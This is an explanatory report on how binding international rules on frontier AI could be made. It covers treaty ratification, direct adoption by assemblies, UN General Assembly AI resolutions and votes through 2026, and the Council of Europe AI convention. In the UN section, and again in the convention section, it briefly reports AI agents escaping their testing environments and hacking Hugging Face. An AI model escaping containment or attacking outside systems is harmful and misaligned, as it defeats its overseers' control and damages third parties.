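# Binding AI Rules Adopted Directly by an International Assembly, Without a New Treaty

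## How a state becomes bound by an international rule

International law has no general legislature. In most cases a rule binds a state because that state agreed to it, usually by joining a treaty, a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to it. But the members of some international organizations have given an Assembly (a body in which every member state has a seat and a vote) or a Council (a smaller, usually elected body that acts for the whole membership) the power to make binding rules in a limited field. These rules take effect without each state having to approve them separately. Governments already make some of their rules on disease, shipping, aviation and motor vehicles this way.

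The same method is worth considering for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because developers change these models and how they train them within months, so a safety rule written around today's models soon becomes outdated. Companies also build them in very few countries, chiefly the United States and China. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, the campaign group PauseAI ranked those two first among the parties it wanted, followed by the European Union. If both countries refused a rule, it would not cover most frontier development, even if 150 other states accepted it.

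### The steps of an ordinary treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets the default rules for making treaties. Governments first negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes the wording. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must agree to adopt the text, although at an international conference two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough. Adoption does not oblige a state to follow the substance of the treaty, and signature usually creates only a weak duty. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty's obligations, usually after approval at home. Even then, the treaty does not bind the state until it enters into force, which may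 be later.

The gaps between these steps can be long. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on negotiable cargo documents on 15 December 2025, but under the UN's published schedule, states could not sign it until the second half of 2026. States adopted an agreement on biodiversity in the high seas in June 2023, and it met its conditions for entry into force on 19 September 2025.

Those conditions strongly affect which states a treaty reaches. By default, every negotiating state must consent before a treaty takes effect, but according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a manual for drafters, no treaty deposited with the Secretary-General has ever used this rule, because universal participation is hard to get. Drafters instead set a number of ratifications, such as two for a 1956 convention on slavery, forty for the tobacco convention of 2003, and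 sixty for the statute of the International Criminal Court. If a treaty would be pointless without particular states, drafters can also require those states to ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them have not ratified it. An AI treaty that required ratification by the United States and China would cover both if it took effect, but either could prevent that by not ratifying.

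Amending a treaty normally means going through the whole treaty-making process again. Under the Vienna Convention, the rules for making a treaty also apply to amending it unless the treaty sets its own procedure, and an amendment does not bind a party that does not join it. Some parties may then follow the amended text while others keep to the original.

A small change to the Convention on the Rights of the Child illustrates both problems. In 1995 the parties agreed to enlarge the committee of experts that monitors the convention from ten members to eighteen. The change needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which it reached seven years later, on 18 November 2002. Since the amendment formally bound only the states that had accepted it, the committee should have had eighteen members for some parties and ten for the rest. According to the United Nations manual, the parties avoided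 this by treating the change as binding on everyone. They could be relaxed about the size of a committee, but a state that had not accepted a new limit on AI training would have good reason to insist on the old one.

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, worry that a single detailed AI treaty could fix the rules for decades, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend. They favour a framework convention, which starts with general duties and leaves most of the detail to later agreements known as protocols. But protocols need ratification too. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force eleven and twenty-two years after the climate convention on which they build. Most of the delay for Paris came before states had adopted a text, and ratification then took less than a year. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer entered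 into force only four months after its parent convention. Ratification can therefore be quick when enough of the important states already want the same thing.

### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | What gives it legal force | How a state stays out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Nothing; it asks states to act without obliging them | It need do nothing | UN General Assembly resolutions on AI |
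| Treaty | Each state's own ratification | It does not ratify | The Council of Europe's AI treaty |
| Direct adoption with an opt-out | The vote of an organization's body, unless a state refuses in time | It gives notice within a set period | The World Health Assembly's health regulations |
| Direct adoption without an opt-out | The vote of an organization's body | It leaves the organization or treaty | Additions to the Rotterdam Convention's list of chemicals |

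Recommendations can be quick to adopt because a government that ignores one breaks no legal duty. Some researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues think AI treaties are out of reach for now and would rather build on "soft law", meaning voluntary instruments such as recommendations, resolutions, codes and standards.

In direct adoption, an organization's body makes a rule by vote, and the rule binds members without each ratifying it. Many treaties have a conference of the parties, in which every party sits. *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* (Meyer, 2014) describes these conferences as essentially "international legislatures". The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, lets its conference adopt some rules that parties can refuse and others that they cannot. A new annex, which is a technical attachment to the treaty, takes effect after a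 year for every party that has not refused it in writing. Parties cannot refuse changes to the list of chemicals under the convention's controls. The conference makes these changes by consensus, so a single party can keep a chemical off the list, but a change that is adopted binds every party from a stated date.

Opt-outs usually go together with tacit acceptance, a procedure that counts silence as consent. Silence can also bring a rule into force for all members at once. Under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, a proposed amendment enters into force if no party rejects it within eighteen months. One rejection stops that automatic process for everyone, so the blocking threshold, the number of objecting states that halts a rule, is one. An opt-out lets a reluctant state exempt itself while the others go ahead, whereas a blocking threshold lets it stop the rule for everyone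 if enough states object.

Where neither protection exists, much depends on how votes are weighted and which states hold a veto. At the International Monetary Fund, three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the voting power can approve certain amendments that bind the dissenters as well (Helfer 2007, *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*). The United States holds more than 15 percent and can therefore block such an amendment alone. Amendments to the UN Charter bind every member once two-thirds have voted for them and two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified them.

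### Consent given in advance

Direct adoption still rests on consent, which a state gives earlier and in a more general form. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. But states may express consent by any means they agree on, and the default procedure for amendments applies only where a treaty doesn't set its own. An organization's founding treaty, which defines what its bodies may decide, can therefore include a clause that lets an Assembly or a Council make rules later. A state ratifies the founding treaty once, including that clause, and its duty to follow the later rules comes from that ratification. Even if most of its members want binding rules on AI, an Assembly can adopt them only under a clause that is already in force and broad enough to cover the subject.

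Lawyers disagree about how much this advance consent is worth. Helfer reports an argument, which the legal scholar Oona Hathaway set out without necessarily endorsing, that a state joining such an organization knows its obligations will evolve even if it cannot foresee each decision. He also cites Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction" because accepting a procedure is different from accepting the substance of its results. Helfer leans towards Tomuschat's view, and classes any obligation as nonconsensual if it binds a member that has not itself accepted it.

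Legally, the ratified clause is enough, and a government that breaks a validly made rule cannot excuse itself by saying that it voted against it. The doubt has more force as a prediction of what governments will do. Helfer argues that ordinary treaties suffer from a "participation deficit", because the states that matter can stay out, but that binding them without their specific agreement tends to reduce compliance. International law has few means of enforcement, so a government that never wanted a rule, and finds it hard to renegotiate or leave, may well disobey.

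He does not think the trade-off is inevitable. In some problems, each state is better off complying as long as the others do, and a rule that binds everyone gives them the assurance they need. He puts much of the effort against international terrorism in this group. In others, such as global environmental protection, each state gains by letting the rest bear the burden, and a binding vote does not remove that incentive. Frontier AI could be either kind of problem. If the United States and China would each accept limits provided the other did, direct adoption might help hold them to those limits. If each would prefer to press ahead while the other held back, an Assembly vote would do little without some way to check compliance and penalize cheating.

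Direct adoption is also less common than talk of a decline in state consent might suggest. Helfer wrote in 2007 that the consensual approach to treaty-making had eroded over the previous 25 years. But Krisch, in *The Decay of Consent* (2014), found that international law had kept much of its consensual character in competition law, climate change and terrorism financing. Governments were increasingly working around it through informal arrangements and unilateral action. According to the United Nations manual, states are also generally reluctant to accept amendments that bind them without their agreement.

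### Speed of change and uneven participation

In practice, these procedures differ in speed of change and uneven participation. Speed of change is the time from a formal proposal to alter a rule until the alteration binds states. It includes the time states need to adopt a new text and the time from adoption to entry into force. Direct adoption mainly shortens the second period. Participation is uneven when different rules bind different states, or when some states have no binding rule at all. The number of states outside a rule is a poor measure of this problem. For frontier AI, it matters whether developers train their models in those states or could easily move there to do so.

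The need for speed is clearest with compute thresholds. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model above which a rule applies. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and governments can monitor computing hardware because its supply chain is concentrated, so the measure works as a first filter for models that need closer examination.

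Between 2023 and early 2025, proposals for international agreements set very different thresholds. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the lowest, 10²¹ operations. Tolga Bilge proposed 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and PauseAI 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times the lowest. Domestic rules of the period were mostly looser. The EU's AI Act set 10²⁵ for models that it treats as posing systemic risk, while President Biden's 2023 executive order and SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, used 10²⁶.

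Any threshold negotiators choose will become outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* every year. A new threshold that is exactly right when a government proposes it, but takes *d* years to bind, will be too high by a factor of *g*ᵈ when it takes effect. If *g* is 2, the threshold will be about 12 percent too high after two months and twice as high as it should be after one year. After seven years, the time it took to enlarge the children's rights committee, it will be 128 times too high. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect. It pushes more ordinary models over any fixed threshold, so a limit meant for a handful of frontier systems eventually covers many unremarkable ones.

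Proposals from these years allowed for the compute threshold to be revised. Miotti and Wasil wanted the parties to their treaty to meet at least once a year in Geneva to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argued for revision as often as "every couple of months". The domestic texts gave the task to the EU's AI Office, the US Secretary of Commerce, or a department of the California government. The nearest international equivalent would be an Assembly or a Council with the power to amend an annex.

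These figures are now dated. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California enacted a different law, SB 53, that September, keeping the threshold at 10²⁶. PauseAI also wanted its limit to cover any model likely to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, but OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 series. The measure itself has also become harder to define. Researchers already disagreed in early 2025 about whether to count only the main training run, or also the computation used to refine a model afterwards and run it for users. Both have grown in importance since, as models that reason at length before they answer have become standard. A body that could change only the number would have to ask its members for a new treaty as soon as the definition needed changing.

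## UN General Assembly resolutions on AI

The UN General Assembly already has the membership that a worldwide AI rule would need. All 193 members of the United Nations, including the United States and China, have one vote each. Since March 2024 the Assembly has adopted three resolutions devoted to the civilian uses of AI, but none of them obliges a government to regulate the AI companies on its territory. The governments that wrote the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, refused in 1945 to let the Assembly make law, and no amendment has changed that.

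### What the Charter allows

Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter set out what the Assembly may do on policy. Article 10, the widest, lets it discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations to member states or to the Security Council, which has primary responsibility for peace and security. Article 11 covers the general principles of peace and disarmament, but the Assembly must refer any question that calls for action to the Council. Under Article 12, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is handling it, though in practice the two bodies have long worked on the same disputes at the same time. Article 13 requires the Assembly to start studies and make recommendations to promote economic and social cooperation and encourage the development of international law. Article 14 lets it recommend ways to settle situations that could harm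 the general welfare or relations between countries.

These articles put few limits on the subjects the Assembly can address. It could recommend that no company train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It could also ask governments to draft a treaty containing that limit, then adopt the text and invite states to join, as it did with the 2025 convention on cargo documents. The limit would still bind only the states that ratified the treaty.

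The Assembly can bind its members on matters of running the UN itself. For example, it elects the non-permanent members of the Security Council and admits new member states on the Council's recommendation. Its most important power of this kind is under Article 17, which lets it approve the UN budget and requires members to pay the shares it assigns them. The United Nations reported that the budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, after a cut of about 15 percent.

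In the 1960s, the Soviet Union and France tested this duty by refusing to pay for peacekeeping missions they opposed. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1962 that these costs were expenses of the organization, which the members had to share. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote under Article 19, which applies to members that owe two full years of dues. The Assembly feared a Soviet walkout and avoided voting for most of a session, and in 1965 the United States stopped pressing for enforcement. Smaller debtors still pay to keep their votes. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, a meeting summary from February 2026, lists Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo among them. But according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary)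 Approves Five Texts* (2026), unpaid dues for the regular budget reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. So even where the Assembly's decisions are clearly binding, many governments pay late or only in part.

The Assembly's budget power affects AI only indirectly. The Assembly can require the United States to help pay for a panel of AI scientists, but not to act on the panel's findings.

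### The resolutions and the votes

Between 2024 and 2026 the Assembly's handling of civilian AI went from consensus to an open split.

| Date | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on AI capacity in developing countries | Adopted without a vote |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
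| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| 25 November 2026 | Draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue, in committee only | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions |

The United States led the first resolution. According to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, more than 120 states co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages governments to develop their own rules for AI, to find and reduce the risks of AI systems before people use them, and to guard against discrimination and misuse. It also calls for funding and technology transfer to developing countries. It created no rules and started no process for drafting a binding agreement.

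China sponsored the second resolution, which asks states to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and the United States supported it. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) says that 140 countries backed the Chinese text. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, so that figure must be a count of declared supporters. Within four months, the two leading AI powers had each sponsored a resolution and let the other's pass.

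In September 2024 the Assembly decided, in a broad declaration called the Pact for the Future, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. It took eleven months to agree on the details. The third resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up both as purely advisory bodies. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. They write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year and is open to governments, companies and others. Its two chairs close each meeting with a summary. Neither body deals with military AI.

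In February 2026, the Assembly voted on the Panel's membership, a list of 40 names put forward by Secretary-General António Guterres. It would probably have approved the list without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of a Russian nominee. The news agency AP reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

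By November those allies were on the other side. Russia had introduced a draft resolution on support for the Panel and the Dialogue in the Second Committee, where all Assembly members discuss economic and financial questions before the full Assembly votes. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Brazil, China and India among the supporters. The text affirms the UN's central role in the global discussion of AI. According to Vedomosti, it also warns against letting a handful of companies and states monopolize the technology.

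The figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release. Russia's mission to the UN dated the vote a day earlier, on 24 November, and the Russian news agency TASS counted 42 abstentions. The different abstention count does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count towards a majority. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December 2026, and no vote there had been reported by 5 December.

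The 57 votes against the draft included states that support a UN role in AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. All of these countries had supported the Panel. Russia's sponsorship probably reduced support for the draft, though none of the reported objections mentions it. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue, in 2027. The 2025 resolution had left those travel costs to voluntary donors.

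Still, the vote count matters to whether the Assembly might one day make binding rules. The draft won 58 percent of the votes cast for and against, which is enough for an ordinary recommendation. But the Charter requires two-thirds on what it calls important questions, such as the budget and recommendations on peace and security. Two-thirds would have been 91 of the 136 votes, twelve more than the draft received.

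### The American objection and the replies

American policy has reversed since Thomas-Greenfield's speech. The change was not yet visible in August 2025, when the Assembly created the Panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarizes that meeting and reports no American statement on AI, although the US representative demanded a vote on another item the same morning. Later that year, the United States voted against a resolution on military AI similar to one it had supported in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation said the text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it.

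In February 2026 Lauren Lovelace of the US mission set out the fullest version of the case against the Panel, calling it an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said that AI would decide economic and strategic competition in this century, and that the United States meant to speed up its development and would not give up authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the UN had not chosen the Panel's members transparently.

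The complaint about how the Panel's members were selected is the easiest to answer. Guterres said that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, and two of the members are American. But Washington is not alone in its concern about the Panel's independence. The United Kingdom welcomed the Panel but urged its members to publish the procedures they would use to weigh evidence and settle disagreements.

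The American position on mandate and competence is legally weak. Article 13 expressly provides for studies and recommendations on economic and social cooperation, and a panel that may not prescribe anything is hardly regulating. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Security Council meeting on AI that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

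Governments that want a UN role give different reasons for it. Many developing countries want a say in the rules. Uruguay, speaking in February for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for international frameworks that guarantee those countries a part in shaping AI governance. Cuba made the same argument in November. Spain's representative said that no state could build the necessary rules by itself. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked American motives. According to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews, he said that opposition to global governance served some major powers' attempts to keep their technological lead through monopoly. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused the companies of bypassing the UN and its Panel.

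These governments do not all want the same thing. A state that mainly wants access to computing power and training could be content with recommendations and aid, but one that fears losing control of advanced systems needs limits on companies in other countries, which a recommendation cannot impose. In the September debate, Guterres came closest to the second concern when he called for work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight.

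### How a recommendation can gain legal weight

The American fear of drift has some basis, because a recommendation can contribute to binding law, either as evidence of customary international law or as a source of principles for a later treaty.

Customary law binds states without a written agreement. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief known as *opinio juris*. In its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of this belief. The Court said that whether a particular resolution is evidence depends on its content, the conditions of its adoption, and whether states regarded it as stating law. A series of resolutions may also show the belief forming gradually.

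The Assembly had by then condemned the use of nuclear weapons as illegal for decades, starting with a 1961 resolution that passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The Court found that these resolutions showed deep concern but did not establish a legal ban. Many states had voted against several of them or abstained, and the nuclear powers and their allies continued to rely on deterrence.

The AI resolutions are weaker evidence of customary law than the nuclear ones were, mainly because the nuclear resolutions declared a specific act illegal, while the AI resolutions mostly encourage and invite. The 2024 text does say that states and companies must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, but this largely applies obligations that states already have. None of the three resolutions limits training, requires a safety test or obliges a developer to report an accident, so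 they contain no AI safety rule that could become customary law.

The conditions of adoption are less favorable than they first appear. The Assembly adopted all three resolutions by consensus, and the two votes in 2026 concerned appointments and procedure. But consensus only means that no state asked for a vote, and a government can easily accept a text that requires nothing of it. On the November draft, 42 percent of the votes cast were against, a sharper division than over the 1961 nuclear resolution.

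The most serious obstacle to a customary rule on AI is the position of the United States. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice said that a rule can become customary within a short time, but only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For frontier AI, those are chiefly the United States and China. A state is also exempt from a customary rule if it objects clearly and persistently while the rule is forming. The United States has so far rejected UN governance of AI in general terms, and a court might require an objection to the particular rule. But it could easily make that objection if a safety norm began to emerge.

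In 1965 the legal scholar Bin Cheng suggested that the Assembly's unanimous resolutions on outer space might amount to "instant" customary international law, because all states, including both space powers, had accepted the principles as law. The idea has not prevailed. In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of international law, concluded that a resolution cannot by itself create a customary rule.

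The same space resolutions are the quickest example of the treaty route. In December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space. It said that no country could claim territory there and that governments were responsible for their nationals' activities in space, including those of private companies, which they had to authorize and supervise. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the text beforehand, and both told the Assembly that they would respect it. The principles went almost unchanged into the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October, less than four years after the declaration. This is an encouraging precedent for AI in one respect, because it made governments answerable for private firms when very few states were active in space.

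Other declarations took much longer to become treaty law. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two covenants based on it did not enter into force until 1976.

The AI resolutions lack what made the space declaration work, namely definite principles that a treaty could copy and an agreement between the two leading powers. The closest current parallel to the Soviet-American understanding of 1963 is outside the Assembly, in what the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Within the UN, the most likely starting point for such principles is the work of the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue, who are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Their conclusions will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation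 that came with the Pact for the Future. The review, in the session that opens in September 2027, may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. This process could produce a declaration of principles, but a treaty based on it would still need ratification.

### Speed and reach

A recommendation needs no ratification, and any effect it has begins on the day of the vote. The Assembly meets every year and can replace an earlier text whenever a majority wants to. In the earlier illustration, the computation needed for a given capability halved every year. At that rate, a compute threshold that the Assembly recommended and reset each autumn would never be more than about twice as high as it should be.

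Negotiation would probably take longer than the voting rules suggest. Almost seventeen months passed between the decision to create a Scientific Panel and the appointment of its members, even though the Panel was only advisory and hardly anyone objected to it in principle. Once appointed, the Panel worked quickly. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Panel had published an account of the episode by the time the Assembly opened in September. An Assembly with the power to change a threshold could use that kind of reporting to decide when to change it.

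On paper, a resolution also covers all 193 members, including those that voted against it, so no developer can escape it by moving to another country. But a recommended limit on frontier training would restrain American companies only if the United States chose to apply it, and the US president has told the Assembly that AI is something "we're going to encourage", "not rein it in".

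## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The General Assembly cannot set binding rules on AI, but a treaty can, and the first to do so is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. The convention is still not in force, more than two years after governments began to sign it.

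### Two years and one ratification

The drafting was fairly quick. A committee of government representatives began work in 2022. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), EU officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had a negotiating mandate that November, and serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Committee of Ministers, in which every member state has a seat, adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day.

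The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states (Council of Europe, 2024). It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

The treaty registers show only one ratification, by the EU, though other sources differ. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May. The Council of Europe's own page on the treaty also names the EU as the only party. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified, which is true of states but overlooks the EU. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, contains a much larger error. It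 announced that the United Kingdom, France and Norway were among those that had ratified, and that the convention would enter into force that November. None of the three has ratified, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including three from member states. If all four came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The fifteen member states that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino, are the most likely to ratify. Legally, ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough, and the treaty would then be in force without binding the United States or the United Kingdom.

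The EU took twenty months from signature to ratification, even though it already had a detailed AI law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) date from June 2025, nine months after signature. The European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101 in March 2026, and the EU's governments then had to agree. A country without an AI law may have to write one before ratifying.

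The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain why other governments are holding back. By signing, a government can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty. Ratifying would demand more, both because it requires further domestic work and because a conference of the parties would start to monitor and interpret the convention. Governments that see AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security may not want to accept that before their competitors do.

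The United States remains a signatory, but an administration that rejects international governance of AI is unlikely to ratify. China took no part in the drafting, so it cannot sign. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers could invite China to join, but only with the consent of every party.

### What parties must do

The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from their design to their retirement. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to protect values such as privacy, equality, transparency and accountability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to learn enough about it to contest its decisions, and to complain to an authority. Parties must also have measures to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, including testing before first use "where appropriate", and must consider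 whether to ban some uses.

The word "maintain" means that a government can comply with laws it already has. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention creates no new human rights obligations, and a party may carry it out through administrative guidance or other non-binding measures. The convention contains no compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities, so a developer could train a model of any size without breaching it.

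Parties need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

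The research exemption may be the most serious of these gaps for frontier AI, because some of the risks arise before a company releases anything. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in OpenAI's testing environments. If the systems in such a case were not yet available for use, the convention would apply only if the testing had the potential to interfere with people's rights, and governments could easily disagree about whether it did.

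Duties also differ between parties because the convention lets each party choose how to cover some private companies. Each party must apply all the convention's principles and obligations to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the same principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can amend its declaration at any time.

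Norway declared that it would apply all of the treaty's obligations to private companies. The EU promised to do so through its AI Act and other EU law. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead, which the explanatory report allows to be voluntary. A developer could therefore face binding law in one country and a voluntary code in another, while both governments comply with the treaty.

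Hoxtell traces this compromise mainly to the United States, which wanted to regulate only public uses of AI. The Biden administration had no general AI law from Congress to build on and did not want to get ahead of domestic policy. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility. Many European governments, including those of Germany and France, preferred wide membership to a demanding text. They could accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in their own markets anyway. Civil society groups such as Access Now warned that the result could be a declaration of principles with little binding force. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, a consultative body of national legislators, regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

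The negotiators gave up strict duties on companies to attract more countries, and so far none of those countries has ratified the treaty. A weaker text may still have been the only one the United States would sign.

### Changing the text

Once the convention is in force, an amendment must go through five steps:

1. A party, the Committee of Ministers or the conference of the parties proposes a change, and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe sends it to all parties.
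2. If the proposal did not come from the conference, the conference gives the Committee of Ministers its opinion.
3. The Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the amendment.
4. The parties receive the approved text and decide, each under its own procedures, whether to accept it.
5. The amendment enters into force for everyone on the thirtieth day after the last party has accepted.

Every party must accept an amendment to the AI convention. The convention sets no deadline for answering and, unlike the psychotropic drugs convention, does not count silence as consent, so a party can block an amendment by refusing it or by never answering. Leaving the convention is much faster and takes three to four months from the date of notice.

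According to the explanatory report, the convention requires unanimity so that it develops uniformly and every party shares equally in the decision. The rule prevents the kind of split the children's rights convention faced, but it becomes harder to satisfy as more states join. Suppose each party has a 90 percent chance of accepting a given change within two years, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept in time is about 59 percent with five parties and about 11 percent with 21, the number that have signed so far.

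The Council of Europe's earlier treaties give some idea of how long such a change would take. The protocols in the table all add to or amend the European Convention on Human Rights. The dates for Protocols 1 and 2 come from the Council of Europe's treaty summaries.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Wait | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1, on property, education and elections | March 1952 | May 1954 | 2 years 2 months | Ten |
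| Protocol 2, on advisory opinions | May 1963 | September 1970 | 7 years 4 months | All parties |
| Data protection convention | January 1981 | October 1985 | 4 years 8 months | Five member states |
| Cybercrime convention | November 2001 | July 2004 | 2 years 7 months | Five, including three member states |
| Protocol 14, on court procedure | May 2004 | June 2010 | 6 years | All parties |
| Protocol 15, on court procedure | June 2013 | August 2021 | 8 years 1 month | All parties |
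| AI convention | September 2024 | Not yet | 2 years 3 months so far | Five, including three member states |

The cybercrime convention is the fairest comparison for the AI convention's entry into force because it had the same conditions. To match its pace, the AI convention would need its four missing ratifications by the end of December 2026. The cybercrime convention now has more than 70 parties, including the United States, so a slow start does not rule out later success.

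The protocols that every party had to ratify are a better guide to how long amendments might take. Protocol 15 took eight years, although one of its main changes was only to cut the time limit for applying to the European Court of Human Rights from six months to four. Every party except Russia had ratified Protocol 14 by the end of 2006, and Russia held it up until 2010. Protocol 11, the quickest of the major reforms, took about four and a half years.

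On that record, an amendment to the AI convention would take roughly four and a half to eight years. If computing needs halved every year, as in the earlier illustration, a new compute threshold would be 23 to 256 times too high by the time it took effect. A small group of willing parties could move faster. The EU took eleven months from the Commission's proposal to ratification, and some governments can accept technical changes without parliamentary approval. If the process took eighteen months, the threshold would be almost three times too high.

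### Protocols and repeated ratification

According to the explanatory report, the drafters designed this clause for fairly minor procedural and technical changes and considered that major changes could be made through amending protocols. The preamble also recognizes the convention's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues. Adding such protocols is the usual way to deal with slow updating.

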